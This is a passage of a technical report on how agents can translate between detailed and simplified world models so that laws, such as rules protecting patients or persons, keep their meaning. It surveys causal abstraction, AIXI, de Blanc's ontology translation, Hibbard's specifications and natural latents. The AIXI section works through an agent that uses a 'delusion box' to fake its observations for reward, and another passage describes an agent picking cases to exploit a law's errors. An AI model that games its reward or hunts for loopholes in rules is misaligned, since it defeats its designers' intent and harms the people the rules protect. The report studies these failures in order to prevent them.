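Suppose state 1 is a frail patient sitting down, state 2 is the same patient standing up, and harm is a fall. A robot must obey the law "Never give a patient more than a 40% chance of falling". If the robot groups both states as "safe", it will calculate a 30% chance of a fall from asking her to stand and conclude that the law allows it, when the true chance is 50%. This could happen even if its records were flawless and 30% were exactly right for the patients it has watched. Because laws apply to things that make choices, a grouping has to give the right chances when the robot acts, not only when it observes.

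Splitting "safe" into "sitting" and "standing" fixes this. In general, designers can start with the groups that the law requires, split any group whose members differ in their chances of reaching another group under some action, and repeat until nothing needs splitting. For a finite system, this always ends with the coarsest exact grouping that preserves the law's distinctions. In the worst case, every state ends up in its own group, so the simpler world is as detailed as the original.

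An agent could also predict with its detailed model and apply g only to the outcome, which would give the correct 50%. But a person who checked its plan in terms of "safe" and "harm" would still expect 30%.

### Interventions and causal abstraction

Causal models allow a more general version of the condition. To intervene on a variable is to set its value directly and ignore the equation that normally determines it. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, require two routes from any allowed intervention i in the detailed model to end in the same place:

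```
g(result of i in the detailed model) = result of ω(i) in the simple model
```

Here ω translates interventions, just as g translates states. In one example, there are 99 voters and a campaign that can air either, both or neither of two advertisements. The voters fall into three groups of 33, and the members of each group respond to the advertisements with the same probabilities. The simple model keeps only each group's vote total and the winner. Airing an advertisement has the same effect on the totals and the winner in both models, but making voter 3 vote yes has no clear counterpart in the simple model. So the abstraction is good for someone deciding which advertisements to buy, but it can't represent bribing a single voter.

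An earlier definition, called *exact transformation*, let people decide which interventions count by choosing ω separately from g. Beckers and Halpern show the problem with two models that each contain two switches. In the first model, one switch controls the other, and in the second, the switches are independent. Suppose people may set only the controlling switch in the first model, and may only set both switches to the same value in the second. Each model then qualifies as an exact transformation of the other, despite their different causal links. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) describes a similar failure, in which a simple model still qualifies after losing one of its causal links.

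Beckers and Halpern fix this by deriving ω from g. A detailed intervention corresponds to a simple one only if g maps the detailed states compatible with the first onto exactly the simple states compatible with the second. They also require g to reach every state of the simple model, so that each of its possibilities has a basis in the detailed one.

The derived ω still handles some interventions awkwardly. For example, a detailed model might describe an object by its mass m, speed v and height h, while the simple model contains only its kinetic energy, ½mv², and its potential energy, 9.81mh. Fixing only the mass leaves every combination of energies possible, because the speed and height could be anything, so it counts as no intervention under the derived ω. Yet doubling an object's mass while its speed and height stay the same doubles both energies. Beckers and Halpern therefore allow interventions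 that set all three quantities together and exclude those that set only the mass.

They expect the most useful abstractions to sort the detailed variables into separate clusters, each of which determines the value of one simple variable. Separate clusters don't suit artificial neural networks, where one concept may be spread over many units that also help to represent other concepts. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) extends the theory to these cases by allowing interventions that modify a mechanism instead of replacing it.

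One of their examples has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and two units that store them in coordinates rotated by 20 degrees. When both inputs are 1, the units hold about 1.28 and 0.60. To change the stored value of the first input to 0 without changing that of the second, both units have to be changed, to about 0.34 and 0.94. Neither unit represents either input on its own, but rotating the coordinates back recovers both inputs. If malice were stored in an agent's mind like this, someone who tested the units one at a time could miss it.

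Few real abstractions are exact, so Geiger and colleagues also measure how inexact an abstraction is. In their example, one model adds whole numbers and a simpler one adds only multiples of ten. If the simpler model rounds everything down, then for 17 + 25, adding first gives 42, which rounds to 40, while rounding first gives 10 + 20 = 30. The two results differ by ten whenever the last digits add up to ten or more. This happens for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of last digits, so the average error is 4.5.

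An average error is a poor guide when an agent chooses the cases. An agent that gained from the error could always choose numbers like 17 and 25 and produce an error of ten every time. Geiger and colleagues note that *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) uses the largest error instead of an average. The largest error is the safer measure when an agent might search for exceptions to a law.

### Raising a person's cholesterol

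A simple variable can also predict well and have no definite effect when someone changes it. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, illustrate this with a hypothetical example about total cholesterol, which has two components. LDL tends to cause heart disease and HDL tends to prevent it. The total is medium when exactly one of the two is high. In their example 20% of people have high HDL and 40% have high LDL, independently of each other, which gives the following shares:

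| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Share of people | Chance of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 48% | 40% |
| High | Low | Medium | 12% | 10% |
| Low | High | Medium | 32% | 80% |
| High | High | High | 8% | 30% |

Someone who only observes these people can use their total cholesterol to predict heart disease. About 61% of those with a medium total have it, compared with 40% of those with a low total. We can't predict from this difference what would happen if we raised someone's total from low to medium, because the effect depends on which kind of cholesterol rises. A drug that raises the total by raising HDL cuts the risk from 40% to 10%, while one that raises it by raising LDL doubles the risk to 80%.

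An experiment might not reveal the problem. A trial of one drug would produce one figure, with no sign that a different drug with the same effect on the total could produce a very different one. Spirtes and Scheines think the most informative answer is the whole range of effects, here 10% or 80%. Someone could also assign probabilities to the possible ways of changing the components, or just answer "can't tell". An agent under a law against endangering people would do well to give the range, because a single figure could hide that one way of carrying out its plan is eight times as risky as another.

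Spirtes and Scheines then change the example so that only the total affects heart disease, with a risk of 10%, 30% or 80% for a low, medium or high total. Now every way of producing a medium total gives a 30% risk of heart disease. But another disease in the example occurs in 20% of people with low HDL and 90% of people with high HDL, so the effect of a medium total on that disease still depends on how someone produces it. "Total cholesterol" would be a good enough term for a law about heart disease, but a bad one for a law about the other disease.

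### Putting both levels into one model

Causal abstraction keeps the detailed and simple models separate and relates them through g. Putting both into one causal graph (a diagram with arrows from causes to effects) is difficult because the components of a total or an average determine its value without causing it as a further event.

*Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a list of quantities X, their mean Y, and a noisy reading Z of that mean. Anyone who knows Y learns nothing more about Z from X. Anyone who knows X can calculate Y, so they learn nothing more about Z from Y either. Yet Z depends on X and Y together. The standard rule for reading independence from a causal graph does not allow this combination, so no causal graph can represent all three facts.

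Their alternative, a *factored space model*, starts with a set of independent factors and treats every variable, detailed or simple, as a function of them. The *history* of a variable is the set of factors it depends on. Two variables are structurally independent if their histories share no factor. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that this holds exactly when the variables are statistically independent however probabilities are assigned to the separate factors.

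Two coin tosses show why the theorem covers every assignment of probabilities. If both coins are fair, seeing the first land heads doesn't help you guess whether the second will match it. But whether they match depends on both coins, so the history of matching overlaps with the history of the first toss, and the two aren't independent in the model. They were independent in the first case only because the coins were fair. If the second coin lands heads 90% of the time, a match is 90% likely after a head on the first toss and 10% likely after a tail.

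In such a model, the temperature of a gas and the energy of each of its particles can both be variables, and the same test of independence applies to both. This could help state how a person relates to the particles in their body. The model doesn't help much with choosing the simple variables, because every function of the factors counts as a variable, including countless functions that nobody would have a word for.

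### Patterns that are really there

Philosophers have asked which of these countless functions should count as real. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, proposed that a pattern in data is real if some description of the data that uses the pattern is shorter than an item-by-item list. Such a description must exist, but nobody needs to have found it.

Dennett's first example is a picture made of ten rows of ninety dots. Each row alternates between ten black dots and ten white ones, so the picture shows five black bars. Listing every dot takes 900 bits, while "ten black, ten white, and so on" takes far fewer. If random noise flips some of the dots, the description must also include the exceptions. With a quarter of the dots flipped, listing the exceptions takes at least 0.81 bits per dot on average, or about 730 bits, so describing the bars and the exceptions is still shorter than listing every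 dot. With half the dots flipped, it is no longer shorter, so by Dennett's criterion the bars are no longer there.

Dennett's second example is the glider in the Game of Life. The cells never move, so talk of a moving glider belongs to a higher level. At that level, another pattern, called an eater, can consume a glider in four steps. A glider's position can also be predicted from its steady diagonal motion, with the same result as running all the cells, so a lone glider satisfies the commuting condition. Stray live cells can break a glider up, so Dennett adds that generalisations at this level need a qualification such as "usually" or "provided nothing encroaches".

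People can in principle build a computer that plays chess out of gliders and eaters in the Game of Life. An observer who recognises it as a chess computer can predict its moves by looking for the best one, without calculating trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps. Dennett thinks that beliefs and desires are real in the same way. Anyone can predict that a person will duck a flying brick, but nobody could do so by following the photons from the brick and the chemical signals in the person's nerves.

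Two observers may both be right to use different patterns in the same data. Dennett imagines Jones, who uses a simple pattern and accepts many errors, and Brown, who has found some order in what Jones treats as noise and expects to be wrong only 5% of the time. If they bet on what comes next, both can get rich. Brown has to work much harder for each prediction, so Jones may even do better by placing more bets. Dennett sees no reason to call either pattern an illusion.

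Dennett takes this further with rival interpretations of a woman named Ella. Brown's account of her beliefs and desires leads him to predict that she will decide to kill herself, while Jones's leads him to predict that she won't. Each has a good record overall and treats his failed predictions as noise. Dennett holds that there may be no deeper fact about which account describes her real beliefs, even after the outcome is known. He still thinks an interpretation can fail by needing ever more far-fetched excuses. But if a law required an agent to stay with anyone who intends suicide, the agent would have to stay with Ella under Brown's account but not under Jones's, and could not settle the matter by finding out which pattern was real.

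Knowing that a pattern compresses data also doesn't tell us how useful it is for making choices. Dennett maintains in a footnote that anyone who finds such a predictive pattern has thereby discovered a causal power, which people can test by changing one thing and seeing what follows. His example is a "Free Lunch" sign that draws bigger crowds in New York than in Tokyo because more people in New York can read it. Total cholesterol is a difficult case for this claim. It helps predict heart disease, and so can shorten a description of patients' records, but changing it has no single effect. An agent that chose its simple world by compression alone could end up with terms like "total cholesterol", which describe the past well but are poor guides to action.

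### Realist and instrumentalist replies

Some realists require more than a short description before they count a pattern as real. Jerry Fodor, a philosopher of mind, held that the pattern of a person's beliefs is real only if it matches structures in the brain. Dennett answers that a clean pattern can arise without a clean process underneath. He starts with a picture in which black dots merely cluster around five positions, then repeatedly picks a small group of dots and gives them all the majority colour. Sharp-edged bars emerge, although the process includes no instruction to draw them.

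Millhouse (2021) offers a realist criterion without Fodor's demand for matching structures in the brain. The shorter the program needed to interpret a physical system faithfully as an instance of a pattern, the better the system instantiates that pattern. In this report's terms, the grounding map must be simple. This would exclude a map that interprets the molecules of a wall as a chess game by listing a separate meaning for every arrangement. The criterion would not always single out one map. In the number game, "corner" can be read as "even number" or as "number in exactly three winning triples", and both readings take only a short program.

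An instrumentalist holds that simple things are tools for prediction and that nothing more needs to be true of them. Dennett compared beliefs to centres of gravity, and the philosopher Peter Smith objected that centres of gravity are useful fictions. Smith argued that it is strictly false that the Earth and the Moon attract each other as two points, though this is a good enough approximation for many calculations. Another philosopher, Fred Dretske, replied to the same comparison that centres of gravity are real, because the combined force acts through a point. Dennett declined to call his view either realism or instrumentalism, but he insisted that success justifies accepting some patterns. He noted that astrologers also see elaborate patterns in events, and that people have become rich by selling those patterns but nobody has by betting on them.

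On either view, an agent could follow a law about persons as long as its map picked out the right cases. But instrumentalism carries a particular risk, because how useful a tool is depends on the user. Dennett borrows an example from William Wimsatt, a philosopher of biology, about animals that eat insects. A bird tracks insects one by one, while an anteater averages over an area full of ants, and each has found a pattern that works for it. An agent that forecasts the needs of a city might likewise do very well with population densities and have no use for individual people. A law against killing a person would then have nothing to apply to in the agent's simple world.

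## Believing only the simpler world, or translating the detailed one into it

Designers could allow the agent only hypotheses written in the simple ontology. Every world it could believe in would then contain persons, so a law about persons would always have something to apply to. Or they could let the agent use whatever model predicts best and translate that model's states into the law's terms. AIXI, the idealised agent with unlimited computing power, uses neither approach.

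### Why AIXI's hypotheses have no labels

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined AIXI as an agent that sends out an action at each step and receives an observation and a reward. Each hypothesis is a program q that takes the actions so far and outputs the inputs that should follow. The prior probability of a history h is

```
ξ(h) = Σ 2^(−length of q), summed over every program q that reproduces the inputs in h
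```

After each input, AIXI drops the programs that predicted something else. It then picks the action with the highest expected total reward under the remaining programs, as *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) explains.

Suppose only three programs remain, with lengths of 10, 11 and 12 bits. The shortest predicts that the next input will be 1, and the other two predict 0. The three programs' weights are in the ratio 4:2:1, so AIXI gives the input 1 a probability of 4/7, or about 57%. If the input turns out to be 0, AIXI eliminates the shortest program, and the other two remain at 2:1.

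This calculation uses only each program's length and output. One program might track every atom in a room, while another stores a compressed table of camera frames. If they have the same length and output, AIXI treats them identically, although only the first contains anything that corresponds to a diamond. More intelligence wouldn't help, because AIXI is by definition the upper limit of one formal measure of intelligence, the expected reward over all computable environments with simpler ones weighted more (*From AGI to ASI*, 2026).

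A goal about inputs, such as receiving pictures of diamonds, needs no labels, but AIXI could achieve it by building a device that feeds such pictures to its camera. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) summarises Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau's study of a general version of this problem. Their agent may have access to a "delusion box" that can replace its observations with any others. Let P be the agent's probability that the box exists, and r its average reward without the box, where the maximum is 1. The expected reward is at least P if the agent uses the box and at most rP + (1 − P) if it doesn't. If r is 0.8, using the box is better once P is above about 83%, and the agent can raise P by exploring.

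### An agent that can believe only in atoms

Suppose designers who know about atoms but not nuclei want an agent to make diamond. They allow it only hypotheses that are simulated universes of classical atoms, in which each atom has a type number and a list of its bonds. They also tell it where its computer is in each universe, and how to predict its camera data from the simulated light reaching the camera. Code that counts type-6 atoms bonded to four others of their type then works in every hypothesis, so the designers have written the grounding map before the agent has seen anything.

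Classical physics fails even for everyday things, since it predicts that a hot object should give off unlimited ultraviolet energy. So suppose the designers have patched the rules to cover everything they have observed so far. The agent then sees the results of new quantum experiments, and none of its hypotheses describes a quantum world directly. But classical atoms can form a computer that simulates quantum physics. The simplest hypothesis that fits the data is now that an enormous computer made of classical atoms is simulating a quantum universe and controlling the agent's camera.

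This hypothesis seems silly to us, but the agent has no better one. Suppose that describing the giant computer and its program takes 10,000 bits more than describing a plain world of atoms. The plain hypothesis has to list every surprising result as an exception, and once those exceptions take more than 10,000 bits, the giant computer is the shorter explanation. The agent's model then contains the detailed world despite the restriction, inside a machine made of the permitted parts.

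The agent will now try to increase the amount of diamond in the outer universe, where it thinks the giant computer is. It isn't obvious what the agent would do, but it would have no reason to make diamond out of the carbon around us, because in its model that carbon is only data in a simulation.

Ruling out quark universes leads to the same choices as believing in them and not caring what happens there. Suppose that an agent does believe in them but gives them all the same value c. The expected value of an action is then

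```
P(atoms) × (expected diamond if the world is made of atoms) + P(quarks) × c
```

No action can change what the world is made of, so the second term is the same for every action and only the first affects the choice. Even if the agent thought the chance of a world of classical atoms was one in a million, it would prefer one gram of diamond in that world to a million tonnes in ours.

Banning computers from the hypotheses would not fix this, because the real world contains computers and the agent has to predict them. Writing the hypotheses in terms of today's physics would avoid this failure only until someone discovered a deeper level of physics.

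An ethical law can fail in the same way. If an agent's hypotheses can include only persons as causes, it will have to explain lightning by supposing that somebody throws it. A law against harming persons would then also protect the thrower, and the agent might sacrifice a real person's interests for the sake of someone who doesn't exist.

A restricted ontology can still work well when the task is narrow. The model that engineers gave Google's self-driving car was enough for driving. As Hibbard notes, it left out the corridors, documents and customers that a passenger would find at her office, but this was harmless because the car had nothing to do there. An agent that must follow an ethical law in most areas of life does not have such a narrow task.

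### A general language of causes and categories

Designers could instead restrict the form of the hypotheses without fixing what the world is made of. One candidate is a *dynamic Bayesian network*, in which each variable at one time step depends, possibly with some randomness, on variables at the same or the previous step. Such networks can represent any computer with a fixed amount of memory, so they rule out very little. But their arrows run from cause to effect, so someone can ask what caused a picture of a diamond, a question that makes no sense for an arbitrary program.

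A richer language might contain objects, causal relations and categories of similar things. The designers would hope that the simplest accurate hypothesis in this language already had a category for diamond, perhaps number 803,844 in a long list. They wouldn't know the number in advance, but they could search for the category by its structure. For carbon, they might look for something made of six each of three smaller kinds of thing and joined to four similar things in a tetrahedron, a description that would exclude carbon-14.

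*OPINE-World* (2026) describes a working agent whose models have roughly this form. The agent is built for ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive games. It is told at the start which actions it can take, but not what they do. A Python function turns each observation into objects with types, properties and relations. The agent also keeps an ordinary-language description of this ontology and a measure of its uncertainty about the objects. Other programs predict rewards and the effects of actions.

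Someone who wanted to forbid this agent from destroying a certain kind of object could pick a type from its list. But they could do so only after the agent had started to learn, because it infers the types from the game. The agent might also divide the objects into types differently than that person would.

A general language also allows the giant computer. If a network has no natural way to represent the environment, the best hypothesis may be a network that simulates some other program, with any diamond hidden in that program. The restriction helps only if the most natural description of the world in the chosen language uses the categories people care about. Whether it does depends on the world as well as the language, so designers can't guarantee it by choosing the language well. The search also needs a structural description of the concept, which is easier to provide for carbon than for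 a promise.

### Models that resemble patterns in the data

*A single principle related to many Alignment subproblems?* (Q Home, 2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, starts from the claim that people, by default, care only about variables they could, in principle, easily optimise or understand. The laws of physics may be very complicated, but the things people value should be simpler.

In the comments, Q Home applies this idea to a long video of dogs. Some simple program can describe the statistics of the dog-shaped patches of pixels. If valuable physical objects cause those patches, a program with a very similar internal structure should describe the objects too. Q Home concludes that if no such program exists, there are no such objects. Designers could therefore consider only models that resemble simple patterns in the data. Finding the most dog-like thing in such a model would be trivial.

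One reader suggested formalising this with a branch of information theory that describes data in two parts. The first part is a program that generates a set of possible videos, and the second identifies the actual video in that set. Q Home replied that this method compares the programs' outputs, although the dogs are represented within the programs themselves. For example, one program might be a model of atomic physics, in which a dog is a stable cloud of atoms. Comparing two videos for similarity would not reveal that cloud.

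The proposal is most convincing for things that behave like their images. When a dog moves across a room, its image moves across the frame, so the two descriptions could well have a similar structure. But a promise may appear in the data as one short sentence and then leave no visible trace until someone keeps or breaks it. No patch of pixels behaves like a promise, yet promises matter to people, so the inference from "no similar program" to "no such object" fails for promises.

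Q Home also says that a formal version would need a measure of complexity that works across different classes of models, and a natural way to connect two models so that the same object can be found in both. The second requirement is very close to the original problem.

### De Blanc's translation between two models

De Blanc takes the other approach and lets the agent adopt a new ontology. His example is an agent that knows classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, its ontology may no longer contain atoms, which would cause an ontological crisis. De Blanc proposes translating each new state into the old ontology and evaluating it there.

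He works this out for *finite-state models*, which have a fixed number of hidden states. At each step, the agent takes an action, the model moves to a state that depends on the action and the previous state, and the new state produces a sensor signal. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ gives the probabilities of moving between states, and a matrix A gives the probability of each signal in each state. The possible actions and signals are the same in both models because they belong to the agent's body.

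Let O₀ be the old model and O₁ the new one. The translation φ assigns each new state a probability distribution over the old states. If U₀ is the old goal, the value of a new state j is

```
U₁(j) = Σ φ(i, j) × U₀(i), summed over the old states i
```

So if φ divides a new state equally between an old state worth 1 and another worth 0, the new state is worth 0.5.

De Blanc wants φ to have three properties. First, it should depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the labels of their states. Second, if the models have exactly the same structure, φ should be an *isomorphism*, a one-to-one matching of their states that preserves that structure. Third, if the models have nearly the same structure, φ should be nearly an isomorphism. He thinks this third case is the relevant one, because two models of the same reality should both resemble it and therefore each other. That is optimistic,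 since two theories can make similar predictions with very different structures.

To measure how close φ is to an isomorphism, de Blanc adds a second translation from the old model to the new one. He writes it φ⁻¹, although it need not undo φ exactly, so ψ is a less misleading symbol. Each model should be able to simulate the other, an idea he takes from bisimulation. Someone should be able to translate a new state into the old model, take a step there, translate back, and get the result that the new model gives. The models should also predict the same sensor signals. The method chooses φ and ψ to minimise

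```
  Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψ T₀ˣ φ)  +  D(A₁ ‖ A₀ φ)
+ Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φ T₁ˣ ψ)  +  D(A₀ ‖ A₁ ψ)
```

Here D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, added up over the columns of the matrices. (De Blanc's printed formula has an extra translation in each sensor term, which makes the matrix sizes incompatible, but his text describes the comparison shown here.)

### A corridor with one more place

De Blanc tests the method on an agent that thinks it is in a corridor with four places. It can move left or right, but stays where it is if it tries to move past an end. It can sense whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five places.

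He thinks the most plausible answer is that the agent should still go to the right end. One could make a strained argument for the place next to it, because the corridor is longer than expected. Any other answer would seem strange.

His program started from random translations and improved them by small changes. It found several local optima, meaning solutions that no small change improves, and the best of ten runs gave this φ:

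```
               new place
old place    1      2      3      4      5
    1        1      0      0      0      0
    2        0      1    0.503    0      0
    3        0      0    0.496    1      0
    4        0      0      0      0      1
```

The ends of the two corridors match, as do the places next to them. The new middle place has no counterpart in the old corridor, so φ splits it almost equally between old places 2 and 3. Only new place 5 corresponds to the old right end, so it gets a value of 1 and every other place gets 0. The agent walks to the right end, as de Blanc hoped.

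The translation is much less accurate about movement. Suppose the agent is in the new middle place and moves right, which takes it to place 4. In the old model, it starts about equally likely to be in place 2 or place 3, so after the move it is about equally likely to be in place 3 or at the right end. Translating back with de Blanc's ψ gives only a 36% chance of place 4 and a 50% chance of the right end. This inaccuracy does no harm as long as the agent plans in the new model and uses φ only to judge the outcome.

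De Blanc's claim that translating a state to the other model and back nearly recovers the initial information holds for the ends, but the new middle place translates back to itself only 28% of the time.

The split would matter more under a law against standing in the place next to the right end, which was place 3 in the old corridor. New place 4 is clearly forbidden. The new middle place counts as old place 3 with probability 0.496, even if the agent knows exactly where it is. Better sensors wouldn't help, because the probability reflects how unclear the old law has become. A goal can give a place half the usual value, but a prohibition either applies or doesn't, so someone also has to choose a cut-off for the probability.

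A translation can also score high without losing anything important. Suppose the corridor really has four places, but the agent discovers that it is carrying a coin whose fixed face it can't see. The new model has eight states, one for each combination of place and face. The natural φ ignores the coin, and the natural ψ gives heads and tails equal chances. The law still means exactly what it did. But the old model can't predict the face, which adds 1 bit to the score for each of the eight states under each of the two moves, or 16 bits in total. By the same formula, de Blanc's five-place corridor scores only about 10 bits.

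The penalty comes from requiring the old model to simulate the new one. Under the last section's condition, simplifying a state and then running the simpler model must give the same result as running the detailed model and then simplifying. This condition works in one direction only, and the world with the coin meets it exactly. A law's ontology is usually much coarser than an agent's detailed model, so most of the score could come from details that the law leaves out.

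De Blanc presents the method as an ad hoc first attempt and says that it would take too much computation for large ontologies. It doesn't cover agents whose sensors or motors change, models with time steps of different sizes, or continuous models. He also questions whether agents should treat uncertainty about which model is right separately from uncertainty about the state of the world. They might instead have a single model, with values for only some of its states, and generalise to the rest. He imagines that, in practice, programmers would write a goal for one ontology they understand and translate it automatically into many others before turning the agent on.

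### A ring with nothing to mark a place

In the corridor, the method can use the ends as reference points. A ring of four places has no ends. Suppose the agent can move clockwise or anticlockwise around it, has no sensors, and follows the law "Never stand at the north place". The agent then replaces its model with another ring of four places whose states have new, arbitrary numbers.

A translation could match new place 1 with north, east, south or west and then match the others in order around the ring. All four rotations predict every move correctly in both directions, so each has a perfect score of zero. But the law forbids a different new place under each rotation. The agent can't tell from structure alone which place the law refers to, just as no amount of play could identify "the top-left corner" in the number game.

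De Blanc's first two requirements conflict here. All four places have the same role in the structure, so a translation that depends only on structure must give every new place a 25% chance of being north. But the two models have identical structures, so under the second requirement the translation must be a one-to-one match, and every such match singles out one place as north. The even split also scores badly, at 32 bits, and makes every place equally forbidden.

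Some mirror images also score zero, because the formula tests the round trip only with a move in the middle. If the places in both models are numbered 0 to 3 clockwise, one example is the pair in which φ sends place i to −i and ψ sends place j to 2 − j, modulo 4. Starting from place 1, φ gives place 3, a clockwise step leads to place 0, and ψ gives place 2, which is correct. But translating place 1 there and back without moving gives place 3, on the opposite side of the ring. Adding a "stay where you are" action would rule out the mirror images and leave exactly the four rotations.

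If the agent had one sensor that responds only at the north place, the sensor terms would rule out every wrong match, so it would not need a separate sensor for each place. Similarly, if Anna and Ben play interchangeable roles in the agent's model, a law about Anna requires something that distinguishes her from Ben.

### Specifications for a model that the agent has yet to learn

De Blanc's method requires an old model in which the goal is already well defined. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard considers an agent that has to learn its first model. Its designers write a specification, and the agent searches the learned model for something that matches. The specification might be a name and address with photographs of a person, or a description in words. The goal then depends on the state of whatever matched:

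```
u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u(h, z), summed over the possible histories z of the model's internal states
```

Here h is the history of actions and observations, and q is the most probable model given that history. The agent averages over the internal states z because it can't see them directly. If it thinks there is a 70% chance that a patient is healthy, and health is worth 1 and illness 0, the value is 0.7.

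Hibbard's first example is a world with three true-or-false variables, s, r and v. At each step, r takes the previous value of s, and v takes the previous value of r. The new s is true if exactly one of the old r and v was true, except that the result flips 1% of the time. The agent can see s and v but not r. Its goal is to output a signal equal to "the environment variable that is not observed".

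No variable has that label, but the agent can infer that one exists. Its observations usually cycle through seven steps, and two true-or-false variables have only four combinations, so there must be at least one more variable. Hibbard argues that, with enough observations, the agent will very probably learn the correct model, in which exactly one variable fits the description.

The agent could also replace its observations with false ones, as with the delusion box. It has no reason to do so, because its goal depends on r, which it infers from its latest observation of s. If it misses that observation, its accuracy drops from 100% to 99%, and continued delusion lowers the accuracy further. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) likewise finds that an agent whose goal depends only on the inner state of the world has no incentive to delude itself, though Hibbard thinks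 his functions differ in spirit from the ones it analyses.

Hibbard shows this with examples but does not prove it for agents in general. In a world without chance, an agent with an accurate model could predict everything without looking, so this kind of goal would give it no reason to keep observing.

The example is easy because the specification describes the variable's position in the model. A second hidden variable would make the specification ambiguous, and if the agent could see all the variables, the specification would match nothing. Hibbard acknowledges both possibilities and says a specification is therefore an assumption about the environment. If nothing matches, the agent may fail or keep learning in case a match appears later. He thinks designers will know enough about the physical world to write specifications that work, and he assumes that algorithms for matching them exist.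 But matching "John Smith is healthy" to an unfamiliar model is most of the problem of building a grounding map.

### Naming unlabelled variables from their causes and effects

Researchers have recently tried to do part of this matching in experiments. In *How Causality Bridges the Semantic Gap*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) start with measurements from a system in which only some variables have names. Their method, CausalBridge, first works out a graph of causes and effects from the measurements alone, adding latent variables where the data require them. It represents the meaning of each known name as a list of numbers, then looks for similar lists for the unnamed variables, such that the lists fit the causal graph. A language model turns the results into words.

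One test of CausalBridge used recordings from a car with twelve channels, such as speed and steering angle, and hid half the channel names. The graph placed one unnamed channel between vertical acceleration and pitch rate, which measures how fast the car's nose tips up or down, and separated it from the steering angle. CausalBridge correctly named the channel "longitudinal acceleration". Another method called it "pitch rate". A third called it "front left wheel speed" and gave three other unnamed channels the same name.

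The table shows how often the name a method produced matched the true name better than it matched any other name in the same system. The competing methods here had no causal graph.

| Share of names hidden | 20% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car recordings, CausalBridge | 80% | 37% | 24% | 22% |
| Car recordings, best rival | 0% | 17% | 8% | 12% |
| Real robot logs, CausalBridge | 42% | 30% | 20% | 12% |
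| Real robot logs, best rival | 17% | 11% | 7% | 12% |

The 80% is less impressive than it looks, because hiding 20% of the names left only about two unnamed channels in each of ten drives. On simulated robot arms, CausalBridge never got more than 14% right. Still, the results suggest that causal structure carries information about what a variable means, especially when the variable can be connected to enough known names.

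The known names serve the same purpose as the sensor at the north place of the ring. Zhang and colleagues say that a causal graph contains no names and that several solutions may fit it. They also found interchangeable variables in the data. On a straight drive, the car's speed channels were perfectly correlated, so the measurements could not be used to tell them apart, and CausalBridge gave two of the three unnamed channels the same name.

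The method can also divide the world more finely than people have. Zhang and colleagues applied it to five questionnaires whose published scoring keys contain 52 latent variables, such as anxiety. CausalBridge found 70, with an average of about 5 questions each, compared with 12.5 in the published keys. It split anxiety into groups that it named "Panic symptoms" and "Anxiety about social interactions", and the judge accepted both as names for anxiety. An agent under a law against causing anxiety would have to recognise that the law covers both groups, which it couldn't learn from the causal graph alone.

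In all these tests, the researchers knew the true names and had hidden them, so they could score the answers. They have not yet applied the method to features inside neural networks, where nobody has a list of true names to check against.

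## Concepts that any good model of the same data must share

De Blanc's method compares two whole models, including many details that a law ignores. Designers' task would be easier if every model that predicted the data well had to contain certain concepts. They could then state the law using those concepts, and the agent could change its model without losing them.

The *natural abstraction hypothesis*, developed mainly by the researcher John Wentworth, is that many different kinds of mind will form roughly the same concepts if they share an environment. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) give some everyday evidence for it in *Natural Latents*. Babies can learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down what it could refer to before they heard it. Separately trained neural networks often develop similar internal representations, and some of these seem to match human concepts.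 The networks are weaker evidence than the babies, because many learn from text and photographs that people made and may have copied human concepts from them.

Two models can make exactly the same predictions with completely different internal structures, as the philosopher W. V. O. Quine pointed out. Wentworth and Lorell therefore ask what else must be true of a concept before one agent can be sure that another agent's model contains it.

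### Natural latents

Suppose Alice and Bob each model the same two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, which could be the first and second halves of a recording. They give every combination of X₁ and X₂ the same probability, but Alice explains the combinations with a latent variable L and Bob with a different one, M. Alice's L is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions:

- *Mediation*: X₁ and X₂ are conditionally independent given L, so L accounts for everything they have in common.
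- *Redundancy*: anyone who knows X₁ alone can work out L, and so can anyone who knows X₂ alone.

The temperature of a gas that has settled down in a closed container comes close to meeting both conditions. Given the temperature, the molecules in one chunk of the gas reveal almost nothing about those in a distant chunk. Measuring any sizeable chunk also gives the temperature. The colour of a bicycle in a photograph may meet only the second condition. Many small patches each show the colour, but they may also share other things, such as the lighting.

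Wentworth and Lorell prove that if L is natural and Bob's M satisfies mediation, then M determines L. Bob's model therefore contains enough information to apply Alice's concept, whatever form his model takes. For two parts of the world, the result follows from an inequality:

```
H(L | M) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | M) + H(L | X₁) + H(L | X₂)
```

H(L | M) is the entropy left in L once M is known, and I(X₁; X₂ | M) measures how far X₁ and X₂ are from independence given M. Mediation makes the first term on the right zero and redundancy makes the other two zero, so M determines L. Intuitively, X₁ and X₂ each carry full information about L, and M contains everything they share, so M must contain L. If the conditions hold only approximately, the same inequality still bounds H(L | M).

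The converse is also true. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent M, because once he knows X₁, X₂ adds no information about it. Alice can be sure that this M determines L only if X₁ determines L. Bob could also use X₂, so X₂ must determine L too, and these two requirements together are the redundancy condition. So among latents that satisfy mediation, only the natural ones are guaranteed to translate into every such model.

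The proof also suggests a grounding map. Bob can use M to generate a plausible X₁, and Alice's rule for reading L off X₁ then gives the value of L. In the ring of four places, structure alone left four equally good matches, but here Alice and Bob share X₁ and X₂, which determine which values of M correspond to which value of L.

### A hidden bit and two sensors

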